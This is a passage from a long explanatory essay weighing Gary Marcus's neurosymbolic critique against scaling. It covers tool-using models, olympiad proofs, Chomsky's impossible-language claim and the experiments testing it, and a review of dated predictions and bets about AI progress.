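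He also cites a 2026 experiment at Tufts University on robots that stack blocks according to the rules of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the best network without a planner. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had trained on, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the networks in none. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. The differences are large, but as Marcus says, the researchers built the hybrid for this purpose. A planner designed for such puzzles would be likely to beat a general controller.

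### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives a cleaner comparison, because Google entered with a hybrid system in 2024 and a language model in 2025. The hybrid combined AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that experts first translated the five non-geometry problems by hand into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system reached silver-medal standard, though some proofs took days.

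In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's four and a half hours. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medalists to mark its model's proofs.

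This is the best evidence against the sufficiency claim as it applies to running systems. In 2024 it was reasonable to argue that proofs at this level needed a symbolic checker, but a year later they didn't. Marcus can reply that Deep Think explored several approaches in parallel, which he counts as a kind of search borrowed from symbolic AI. But if that is enough to make a system symbolic, the claim no longer excludes much.

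His better reply is that nobody outside the companies knows how they trained these models. Symbolic checkers may have graded millions of practice answers, much as the engine helped train AlphaGeometry. That would show that checkers are useful in training, which is a weaker claim than that a reasoning system has to contain one. The 2024 approach also keeps one advantage, since Lean can check a proof without three medalists to grade it.

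### Who gets the credit for tools?

For everyday use, by contrast, developers gave their models more programs to call. In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT write and run Python code. Marcus considers this exactly what Geoffrey Hinton warned against in 2018, when Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a gasoline engine instead of building an electric car. Chollet agrees that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic.

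Marcus's favorite evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, which showed that more training brought diminishing returns on a difficult exam and that tools raised the score substantially. But Grok 4's tools included internet search as well as Python, and looking up an answer isn't symbolic reasoning. He also wrote that developers build in the ability to call code "rather than learning it", which is only partly right. Developers build the interpreter, but OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use its tools.

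In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak revealed the harness but not the model inside it. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, a huge set of nested IF-THEN rules that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it's neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

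The leaked code can't establish that, since it doesn't show how the same harness would perform with a weaker model. A November 2026 column in Infobae has more useful evidence on both sides. By then the best ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness had reached 81.2%, so the models account for most of the rise since March. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that apart from the visual interface, most of what remains handles safety, permissions and automatic checks. But when OpenAI wanted its models always to answer in an exact format in 2024, training alone got them to 93%, and a rule that blocked any token that would break the format got them to 100%. A company that never wants to refund more than $500 would also do better to set that limit in the payment software than to rely on instructions to the model.

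Critics say none of this is the hybrid that skeptics used to recommend. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News accused Marcus of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to the much weaker claim that they should call code. Another pointed out that in 2018 he had already described deep learning as one tool among many. The second commenter is right that Marcus has long wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic methods. The accusation is more convincing if we compare his position with his 2020 program, which called for stored knowledge and explicit cognitive models. A Python interpreter doesn't supply knowledge of everyday subjects such as frogs or dry cleaning. Marcus says that only the first of the program's four parts has arrived, and that adding an interpreter isn't enough for general intelligence.

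The Hanoi puzzle shows how the credit divides. The method fits in three lines:

To move n disks from A to C, move n − 1 disks from A to B, move the largest disk from A to C, then move the n − 1 disks from B to C.

(When n is 0, do nothing.) An interpreter can follow this rule for any n without error, which is the reliability that Marcus said networks lack. But the network recognized the puzzle and wrote the rule, including its variables, which a person did in the hybrids of the 1990s. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page lists a 2025 article by Kautz, "Tools Are All You Need", so at least one leading advocate is evidently comfortable with this newer arrangement.

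Others still reject hybrids. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He told Nature, in an article that Scientific American republished, that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". He rejects hybrids despite his own serious doubts about language models, which Marcus reports with approval in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*.

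### Why nobody can isolate scale

GPT-3 was a fairly clean test of scale, because it was much like GPT-2 but over a hundred times larger. The leading systems of 2026 differ from their predecessors in several ways at once. Developers train them on more text and with far more reinforcement learning, let them reason for longer, and give them better tools. Some of these changes arguably count as scale, but adding a tool such as a code interpreter does not.

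Even with full access, dividing up the credit would be hard, because each part's contribution depends on the others. Suppose that a small model scores 20 on some test, or 25 with tools, and that a large one scores 50, or 80 with tools. The 60-point gain from 20 to 80 can validly be divided in two ways. If the developer enlarges the model first, size and tools each account for 30 points. If the developer adds the tools first, they account for only 5, and size accounts for 55. The AlphaGeometry results show a similar dependence. GPT-4 solved no problems alone and added only one to the engine's 14, while a network trained for the job added 11.

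Outsiders can still switch off a finished model's tools or run different models in the same harness. They can't retrain it without reinforcement learning or symbolic checkers, and the developers, who can, publish little about what each contributes. Marcus accuses the developers of hiding their reliance on symbols. Infobae calls that unfair because OpenAI and Anthropic have written openly about harnesses, although they describe the work as software engineering. The two companies have said much less about training.

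Defenders of scale can claim that learning has taken over work that once required human design, such as choosing points in a geometry proof or translating a puzzle into a program, and Cherny's deletions suggest that this is continuing. Defenders of hybrids can claim that developers still rely on ordinary code when an answer has to be exactly right every time. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call their field a "broad church", and it is now broad enough to include nearly every AI product on sale. Marcus can therefore easily say that hybrids have won, but it is much harder to say which of his four parts the successful systems needed.

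## 2023–2026: Chomsky on ChatGPT and the experiments with impossible languages

Chomsky's main complaint about language models is that they are too strong, whereas Marcus complains that they are too weak without help. Chomsky explained the difference in a 2022 discussion with Marcus, which Milway quotes in *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*. He said that another trillion parameters might fix the failures Marcus collects, but that he couldn't conceive of a remedy for a system that learns things it shouldn't. His example was an impossible language, one whose rules no human could acquire in the normal way. He expected GPT to learn such a language as well as English, or better. He compared this to a periodic table that lists impossible elements with the real ones and doesn't distinguish between them.

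### Two claims in one essay

The essay that Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published as *The False Promise of ChatGPT* makes two claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The first claim is that machine learning describes and predicts but doesn't explain. Someone who drops an apple can describe what happened ("The apple falls") or predict it ("The apple will fall if I open my hand"). An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity, and that without gravity the apple wouldn't have fallen. Accurate predictions don't refute this claim, because the authors grant that predictions can be correct.

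The second claim is that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and are "by design, unlimited in what they can 'learn'". Researchers can test this, and the essay linked to a single supporting experiment.

The authors also guessed that a program might misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought it might take the sentence to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that he ate something. Anyone with a chatbot can test this modest claim about capability.

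### Piantadosi and the replies

Piantadosi published "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language" the same year. In Milway's summary, Piantadosi argues that Chomsky is wrong to hold that data and statistics alone can't produce an adult's command of language, because the model behind ChatGPT simulates that command from them alone. Piantadosi stressed that the network's design was "relatively unconstrained" and expected training on small amounts of text to improve.

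Some of Piantadosi's evidence was ChatGPT's output. He asked it for ten sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and got ten with the same structure, none of them completely meaningless. He attributed this to meaningless language being rare in the training data. Milway points out that people rarely hear it either, yet they can produce it.

Milway also denies that Chomsky ever doubted what statistics could do, since Chomsky has often said that a statistical model with enough data would predict better than any scientific theory. That fits Chomsky's later remarks, but not his 1957 claim that any statistical model must treat his two famous strings alike.

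Roni Katzir, one of the linguists who tested GPT-2 on sentences with two gaps, replied to Piantadosi by pointing to parts of grammar that the models fail to learn. According to *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025), he and Danny Fox added in 2024 that the models miss elementary distinctions, such as the one between a correct sentence and a likely one, and the one between what speakers know and what they manage to do with it.

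Kodner and colleagues objected to the word "unconstrained". They cite a 2020 experiment that trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fit both a structural rule and a word-order rule. Apparently, transformers inferred the structural rule and convolutional networks inferred the word-order rule. This is a good reply to Piantadosi, but it also contradicts Chomsky's essay, because a learner with strong biases isn't unlimited in what it can learn.

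They also doubted that small models had learned as much grammar as their scores suggested. In two-thirds of BLiMP's pairs on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model could get every pair right without learning anything about sentence structure.

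Finally, Kodner and colleagues argued that a language model is a tool rather than a theory. Piantadosi had imagined using a network to find out whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. Kodner and colleagues replied that the physicist already has both hypotheses and uses the network only to choose between them. Networks can also predict how three bodies will move under one another's gravity, a problem with no general formula, but no one wants to replace the theory of gravity with those networks. This argument still allows researchers to use language models to test linguists' hypotheses.

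### What makes a language impossible

The standard examples of impossible rules involve counting. A rule that formed questions by moving the third word to the front would work for "The dog will bark" but not for "The dog in the corner will bark". Hunter (2024) writes in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that rules that depend on phrases are everywhere in human languages, while grammatical rules that can be stated only by counting words are unheard of.

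In one of the earliest experiments, described by Chemla and Nefdt (2024) in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, researchers taught Berber, a North African language, and Epun, an invented language with impossible rules, to Christopher, a savant who spoke many languages. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and their colleagues taught people real and impossible rules of foreign languages and scanned their brains. The impossible rules depended on word positions, for example to mark negation. They found that the two kinds of rule engaged different brain regions.

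So people can learn impossible rules, but apparently as puzzles rather than as language. This complicates comparisons with language models, because the human evidence is about *how* people learn such rules, while most experiments on models measure how fast or how well the models learn them.

The essay linked to a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. They trained recurrent networks on unnatural versions of English, including reversed and partly reversed sentences. The networks still became very accurate at matching verbs to their subjects.

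### Kallini's artificial languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a much larger test. They altered the BabyLM text in more than a dozen ways and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting points. Here is one sentence in two of the impossible languages, with ordinary English and a control for comparison:

| Language | Example |
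|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf . |
| Local shuffle, in groups of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| NoHop (control) | He clean **S** his very messy bookshelf . |
| WordHop | He clean his very messy bookshelf **S** . |

The shuffle looks odd because GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf". In the last two languages, S marks a singular verb and P marks a plural one. NoHop puts the marker right after the verb, and WordHop puts it four words later.

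Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. They plotted perplexity on new sentences as training went on.

The perplexity curves separated after about 500 training steps. Perplexity was highest when every sentence had its own random order, lower when all sentences of the same length shared one scrambled order, and lower again when the shuffling stayed within small groups of tokens. English had the lowest perplexity throughout. But reversed English came much closer to its control, and the curves for WordHop and NoHop were almost the same.

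When Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers alone, they found that GPT-2 predicted them best in NoHop throughout training, though it also learned to predict them in WordHop. They concluded that GPT-2 struggles with impossible languages, which fits the random shuffles but is too strong for WordHop.

They also examined how the models chose between S and P. They gave a network a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its activity with the activity from the plural version, and checked whether it now predicted P. In both languages, information about the subject's number moved from the subject's position to the last position before the marker. The model trained on NoHop just developed this method sooner. GPT-2 seems to handle the impossible rule much as it handles the natural one. If people's brains treat the two differently, this result is stronger evidence for Chomsky than the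 learning curves are for his critics.

### Counting or distance?

Hunter noticed that WordHop's rule, unlike NoHop's, both involves counting and separates the marker from its verb. GPT-2 may do worse on WordHop simply because the marker and verb are further apart. Linguists claim that people easily learn separations that depend on phrases, but not ones that depend on counting.

Hunter's remedy is to compare WordHop with a language that puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is:

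| Counting | Phrases |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee **S** | He clean the bookshelf **S** with glee |
| He clean it with a big **S** red broom | He clean it **S** with a big red broom |

Such text is hard to create automatically because linguists disagree about how to analyze some of the sentences. Still, Hunter is right about what the original comparison can show. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) agree that phrase structure matters here and ask which models could capture the difference.

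### More languages, conflicting results

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) repeated the shuffling and reversal experiments in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. The title comes from Chomsky's joke about a physicist whose theory, "Anything goes", covers all possible laws of nature and all impossible ones. In 11 languages, the real version had lower perplexity than every altered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighboring tokens lowered perplexity very slightly.

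However, no perplexity threshold separated real languages from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three.

Ziv and colleagues tested GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each, for 54 comparisons. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of them, about what would be expected by chance. Swapping neighboring words made the text harder for GPT-2 in eight of the nine languages. But in seven languages it did better when the whole sentence was reversed, and in seven it did better when the first and third words were swapped.

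The two teams divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could have changed the results, but argue that a sound measure of learnability shouldn't depend so heavily on them. They seem to have trained each model only once, since their design needs 81 models and they report 81 hours of computing at about an hour per run. The other team trained each model three times. Many of the curves that Ziv and colleagues compared nearly coincide, so a second run might have changed which was lower.

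Results for reversed English conflict. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder to learn than English, and Ziv and colleagues found it easier. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's prediction error was more than twice as high on reversed text, again with one run for each version. Reversed English is also a debatable example of an impossible language, because reversing a sentence keeps its phrases together.

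The studies agree more in their results than in their conclusions. In both of the larger studies, swapping neighbors usually made a language a little harder for GPT-2 to learn, and neither study found a clear boundary between all the real languages and all the impossible ones. Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is therefore wrong for at least some impossible languages, but the advantage for real languages is small and depends on the test.

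### Perplexity and scale

Perplexity can also be low because a text is repetitive. Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases into fixed orders, some of which no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity fell slightly, even for those orders. The researchers suggest that a fixed order is easier to predict because it removes exceptions like "a beautiful five days". In a second test, which compared pairs of sentences, models trained on orders that no known language uses generalized less well than models trained on real languages.

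Perplexity has a deeper limitation, because a sentence has the same probability in either direction. Suppose that a quarter of two-word sentences begin with "dogs", and half of those continue with "bark":

forward: ¼ × ½ = ⅛

If "bark" never follows any other word, then an eighth of sentences end in "bark", and the word before it is always "dogs":

backward: ⅛ × 1 = ⅛

A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on English, on reversed English, and on English shuffled by any fixed, reversible rule. The gap between two such perplexity curves measures how much further an imperfect learner falls short on one version than on the other, so it should tend to shrink as models improve.

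Model size therefore matters, and nearly all of these experiments used small versions of GPT-2. In November 2026, Jia, Zhang and colleagues tested languages built on Kallini's pattern in *Scaling Makes It Possible: How Large Models Master Impossible Languages*, and reported that large models master them. A model that eventually masters a language may still learn it less easily than English. But if the result holds up, GPT-2's preference for real languages may partly reflect its small size, and Chomsky's claim would fit large models better than the small ones that researchers used to test it.

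Kallini and Potts suggest moving in the opposite direction by weakening language models' almost perfect memory for long stretches of text. They think this might strengthen the models' bias toward keeping related words close together and make the models more like people.

### Do these results rule out language models as theories of people?

Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, think the experiments show that transformers have some of the same biases as people. They point to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict one another to be close together. This helps both a model predicting the next word and a listener processing speech as it arrives. The shuffling experiments support this view, since shuffling over longer stretches consistently made text harder to learn.

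Futrell and Mahowald also listed Mitchell and Bowers's 2020 experiment among their evidence. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objected that they had found nearly the opposite. Their own argument has two steps:

1. A learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so it's no surprise that GPT-2 fails on random shuffles, which contain no word order to learn.
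2. People can't learn impossible languages in the normal way, so a model that easily learns even one of them is not an adequate model of human learning.

This is a strong argument against treating GPT-2 as a complete theory of how people learn language. It does little to refute the weaker claim that some of GPT-2's biases resemble people's. The argument's first step also counts against Chomsky's essay, because if every learner must do badly on something, no program is unlimited in what it can learn.

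Locality only partly supports Futrell and Mahowald's argument, though. It explains why scrambled sentences are hard, but not why human languages have rules about phrases and none about counting. Hunter's comparison would test this second point more directly.

### Asking models or reading their probabilities

All these experiments use the probabilities a model assigns to infer what it has learned. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada prefer to ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. They concluded in 2024 that larger models still don't comprehend language as well as people do. In experiments of this kind, models have been less accurate or less consistent than people.

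Critics reply that judging a sentence takes more than knowing the grammar. A network trained to predict text might have learned a rule and still be bad at answering questions about it. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to matched sentences and found that the models tended to give higher probabilities to the ones people preferred.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, questioned what such a preference means. By "impossible" they mean a sentence that breaks the rules of English, rather than a whole language. A diner's look of disgust might mean too much salt, they argue, but it might also mean too much oregano. They gave eight models sentences that began "John was craving a glass of" and ended in various ways:

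- "cold water" (normal)
- "water cold" (ungrammatical)
- "cold tears" (odd, but drinkable)
- "cold laptops" (grammatical nonsense)

There were 50 sentences of each kind. Surprisal rose more for endings like "cold laptops" than for ungrammatical ones like "water cold", and it rose about as much for endings like "cold tears" as for the ungrammatical ones. If surprisal were a sign of bad grammar in particular, it should have risen most for the ungrammatical endings.

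This shows that a researcher can't conclude from one sentence's low probability that the model treats it as ungrammatical. Hu's method of comparing matched sentences is meant to avoid that problem, so this doesn't refute it. By 2026 Hu and colleagues had also said more clearly that an unlikely message can lower a sentence's probability more than bad grammar does. But Leivada and colleagues have a point about the conclusions people draw from matched pairs. A model that assigns a higher probability to "cold water" than to "water cold" may have learned a rule about adjectives, or "cold water" may just have been far more common in its training data.

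Asking a language model about grammar can also reveal abilities, as it did when Beguš and his colleagues had o1 diagram sentences and find the sound rules of invented languages. Their result makes it harder to claim that such questions are unsuitable for language models in general, though they may still be unsuitable for weaker ones.

The o1 results are also relevant to the essay's remark that such programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Linguists explain a language partly by stating rules that account for unfamiliar words. But Chomsky also wants to know why human languages have some kinds of rules and not others, which a correct diagram of one English sentence doesn't explain.

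## 2018–2026: Dated predictions, and whether the objections were moved or refined

Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility" was precise enough for experiments to count against it. Defenders of scale complain that most objections aren't that precise. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at something trivial and says that the task needs true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critics find a slightly harder one.

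This is known as moving the goalposts, but finding a new fault is sometimes fair. Alexander himself gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. If you said hello an hour into a conversation, it would greet you as if you had just arrived. A programmer could fix that, but a critic could still fairly say ELIZA had nothing like human intelligence.

Four questions help to tell a refined objection from a moved one:

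1. Did the critic make the new claim before the result came in?
2. Does it follow from the original premise?
3. Does it rule out anything that other people could check?
4. If an earlier prediction failed, did the critic admit it?

### Marcus in 2018

Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, in *Deep Learning*. He qualified nine of them with "thus far". They mostly described the systems of the time, so later progress doesn't refute them.

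In a few places he went further, writing that commonsense reasoning was essentially outside the scope of deep learning. His examples were whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He also considered letting networks learn from unlabeled data, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video, but saw this as no advance toward open-ended inference.

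That was one of the most checkable judgments in the paper, and it was wrong. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of unlabeled text, and current chatbots easily answer questions like his. They can also use a new word after reading its definition, which he said deep learning had no mechanism for. (His example was "schmister", a sister between the ages of 10 and 21.)

Marcus also proposed tests that he thought would push researchers beyond the deep learning of the time. In these tests, a system might answer open-ended questions about any video or text, use what it had learned from one game to play another, or build a tent or a shelf from instructions. The tests are useful for judging his later claims because he chose them before GPT-2 existed.

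### Winograd schemas

Researchers had already proposed a more formal test of common sense:

The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Since only one word changes, grammar alone can't give the answer. Hector Levesque, a specialist in symbolic AI, proposed the test in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972. Levesque's strongest claim was that anything that could answer a series of these questions would very probably be thinking in the full sense that people do.

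The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. Researchers then found that a language model could replace "it" with each noun and choose the more probable sentence:

P(… because the trophy is too big) against P(… because the suitcase is too big)

GPT-2 scored about 71% this way in 2019. The same year, a model with extra training on similar problems reached 90%, close to human performance.

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had helped Levesque develop the test, later wrote a paper with three colleagues called "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". They acknowledged in the title that the test had been beaten, but they didn't conclude that networks now had common sense. There was already evidence in 2019 that the original problems were easier than they looked, which weakens the suspicion that Marcus and Davis changed the rules after losing. The researchers who reported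 the 90% had also written about 44,000 new problems and filtered out many that word associations gave away. On the remaining problems, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%.

### The lists of errors

Marcus's best-known examples come from informal testing. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), he reported that GPT-2 gave a total of five when one trophy was added to two on a table. He called the model an experiment in John Locke's theory that minds learn nearly everything from experience, and wrote that "so far it has failed".

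Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, did the same for the next model, GPT-3. They told it that someone with a cold had poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drunk it because they were thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another response, it had a lawyer go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".

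Alexander gave 15 of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested GPT-4 on them the next year.

| Prompts that failed on | Number | Right on newer GPT-3 | Right on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 6 | 4½ | 6 |

Alexander marked the newer GPT-3's answers himself. He gave one half point, to the answer in which the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but knew that it was unusual.

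Davis noticed a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander used only prompts that the old models had got wrong, so he couldn't detect any that the new one had started to get wrong. If a model answers 70% of such prompts correctly, with chance determining which ones, it will also get about 70% of its failures right on a second try, without having improved. When Davis tried the full set from the GPT-3 article, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

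Marcus and Davis also had a selection problem. They disclosed that they had designed the prompts to be hard and dropped those that a game based on GPT-3 answered sensibly. Their list therefore showed that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes, but not how often.

Luck doesn't explain GPT-4's results, because a model with a 70% chance on each prompt would get all 15 right only about once in 200 attempts. GPT-4 may have seen the prompts in training, since they had been online for years, but they mostly appeared in the articles with wrong answers. One commenter reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

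Marcus replied to Alexander before GPT-4, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He wrote that the particular examples didn't matter because the general problems remained, such as physical and social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He said his goalposts were all in *Rebooting AI*, a book he and Davis had finished before they had heard of GPT-2. So the claim wasn't new, and it followed from his view that the models lacked an internal picture of the world.

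Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he didn't say how few mistakes would amount to such a change, so it is unclear what his claim rules out. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed, so the bet couldn't have shown whether he or Marcus was right about scale.

A commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested that if some kinds of problem will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing. This would be a better test than individual examples, which models soon stop failing. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that OpenAI's o1 wasn't making errors that Marcus had identified.

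### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus made his most famous prediction in March 2022, in the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote that the field might "already be running into scaling limits", with larger models faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed to a contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entries by three to one.

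His main target was a 2020 paper from OpenAI. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues had found that a language model's loss, its average surprisal on new text, falls smoothly as the computation used in training increases:

loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. A model that follows the law perfectly will therefore show diminishing returns. Marcus fairly pointed out that predicting words isn't the same as comprehension and that an observed trend can stop.

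The title claimed much more. GPT-4 came out a year later and was widely considered a large advance. In an article that Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus called it "legitimately amazing" but only quantitatively better than its predecessors. In 2025, to argue that GPT-5 was a disappointment, he pointed out that people had seen GPT-4 as a radical advance. He was reporting other people's opinion, so he didn't strictly contradict himself, but it suggests that an improvement can matter a lot even if it is only quantitative.

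By February 2025, Marcus had a more careful version of the argument. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that "pure scaling", adding more data and more chips, hadn't produced general intelligence. This refined his objection rather than abandoning it, because the 2022 essay had criticized the same plan. But that essay had also said that deep learning on its own struggled with reasoning, and reasoning models are still deep learning. That claim looked much weaker after two reasoning models achieved gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad by writing proofs in English.

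In the same article, he predicted that longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified practice material, and would do less well in the open-ended real world. This was one of his better predictions because he made it early, it follows from his views about unfamiliar data, and ARC Prize reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models in 2026.

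Marcus hasn't always been accurate about who said what. He told an interviewer for Communications of the ACM that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 essay. His own 2018 paper opens with a quotation in which Chollet uses it. (Marcus may have meant that he was the first to apply it to language models, since Chollet was talking about vision and speech.)

### Alexander's bet on pictures

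In 2022 image generators had trouble arranging the parts of a picture correctly. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, for example, couldn't reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* describes a $100 bet between Alexander and a reader called Vitor about such problems. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix them. Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

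Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, summarizes the terms of the bet. One of the five prompts asked for a stained glass window showing a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if a model got three of the five right by June 2025, with ten tries at each.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the pictures weren't accurate enough, and he accepted that he had spoken too soon. Forecasters on the site Metaculus were also overconfident, putting the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%, and it didn't happen. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen of Surge AI reported that DALL-E 3 still couldn't correctly draw the key in the raven's mouth, a bell on a llama's tail or a fox wearing lipstick.

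About two and a half years into the bet, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that a newer Google model got four of the five right. Alexander (2025) declared victory again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, this time with good reason. Even Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander was on strong ground about the specifics.

Alexander does well on the four questions. He named a date and a test, and he withdrew a claim that didn't hold up. The problems went away, as he predicted, but it took longer than the months he expected. Vitor's prediction did badly, unless we say that the five prompts never measured the ability he meant.

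Marcus took roughly that position, denying that image models had mastered composition. He had reported months earlier that Grok 3 couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle, so he didn't invent the objection after the bet. While models were still failing, Chen had also asked how well the bet measured understanding of images.

### GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and many disappointed users agreed. He had predicted before the release that the old problems would remain, and he quickly collected examples of illegal chess moves and badly labeled pictures.

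He then explained what he had meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." This explanation fits the text of the 2022 essay better than its title. But models later improved in some of the areas where they were supposedly stuck. He pointed out that GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, and about a year later the best score was around 95%.

Marcus also wrote that researchers at Arizona State University had found his old problem, poor generalization beyond the training data, in "the latest, greatest models". That overstates their experiment. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial letter puzzles, which let them control exactly what the networks had seen. They didn't test GPT-5, though their results were good evidence about how such networks learn.

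He said the prediction he had got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable, which is a mistake about branding. He didn't mention a more important mistake, his 2018 judgment about learning from unlabeled data.

When GPT-6 Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, he said this vindicated him too, because Astra had written itself a symbolic shorthand for each game. GPT-5's failures and Astra's success can both support his view if models fail without symbolic descriptions of the world and succeed with them. But he hadn't said beforehand what a purely neural success would look like, so it's hard to know what result would have counted against him. He did say he expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks, and others can now test that prediction.

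### Predictions by advocates of scale

Advocates of neural networks and scale have made failed predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus noted in the wall essay that deep learning hadn't replaced a single radiologist. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, which didn't happen.

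In May 2022 Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus often quotes this as the pure form of the scaling hypothesis. But de Freitas went on to list remaining work that went beyond making models bigger, including smarter memory, more types of data and "innovative data".

In late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, had leveled off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, much as Marcus had in 2022, that scaling laws were only empirical observations. He described longer reasoning as the next thing to scale. Developers changed their plans, putting more effort into reinforcement learning and giving their models more tools.

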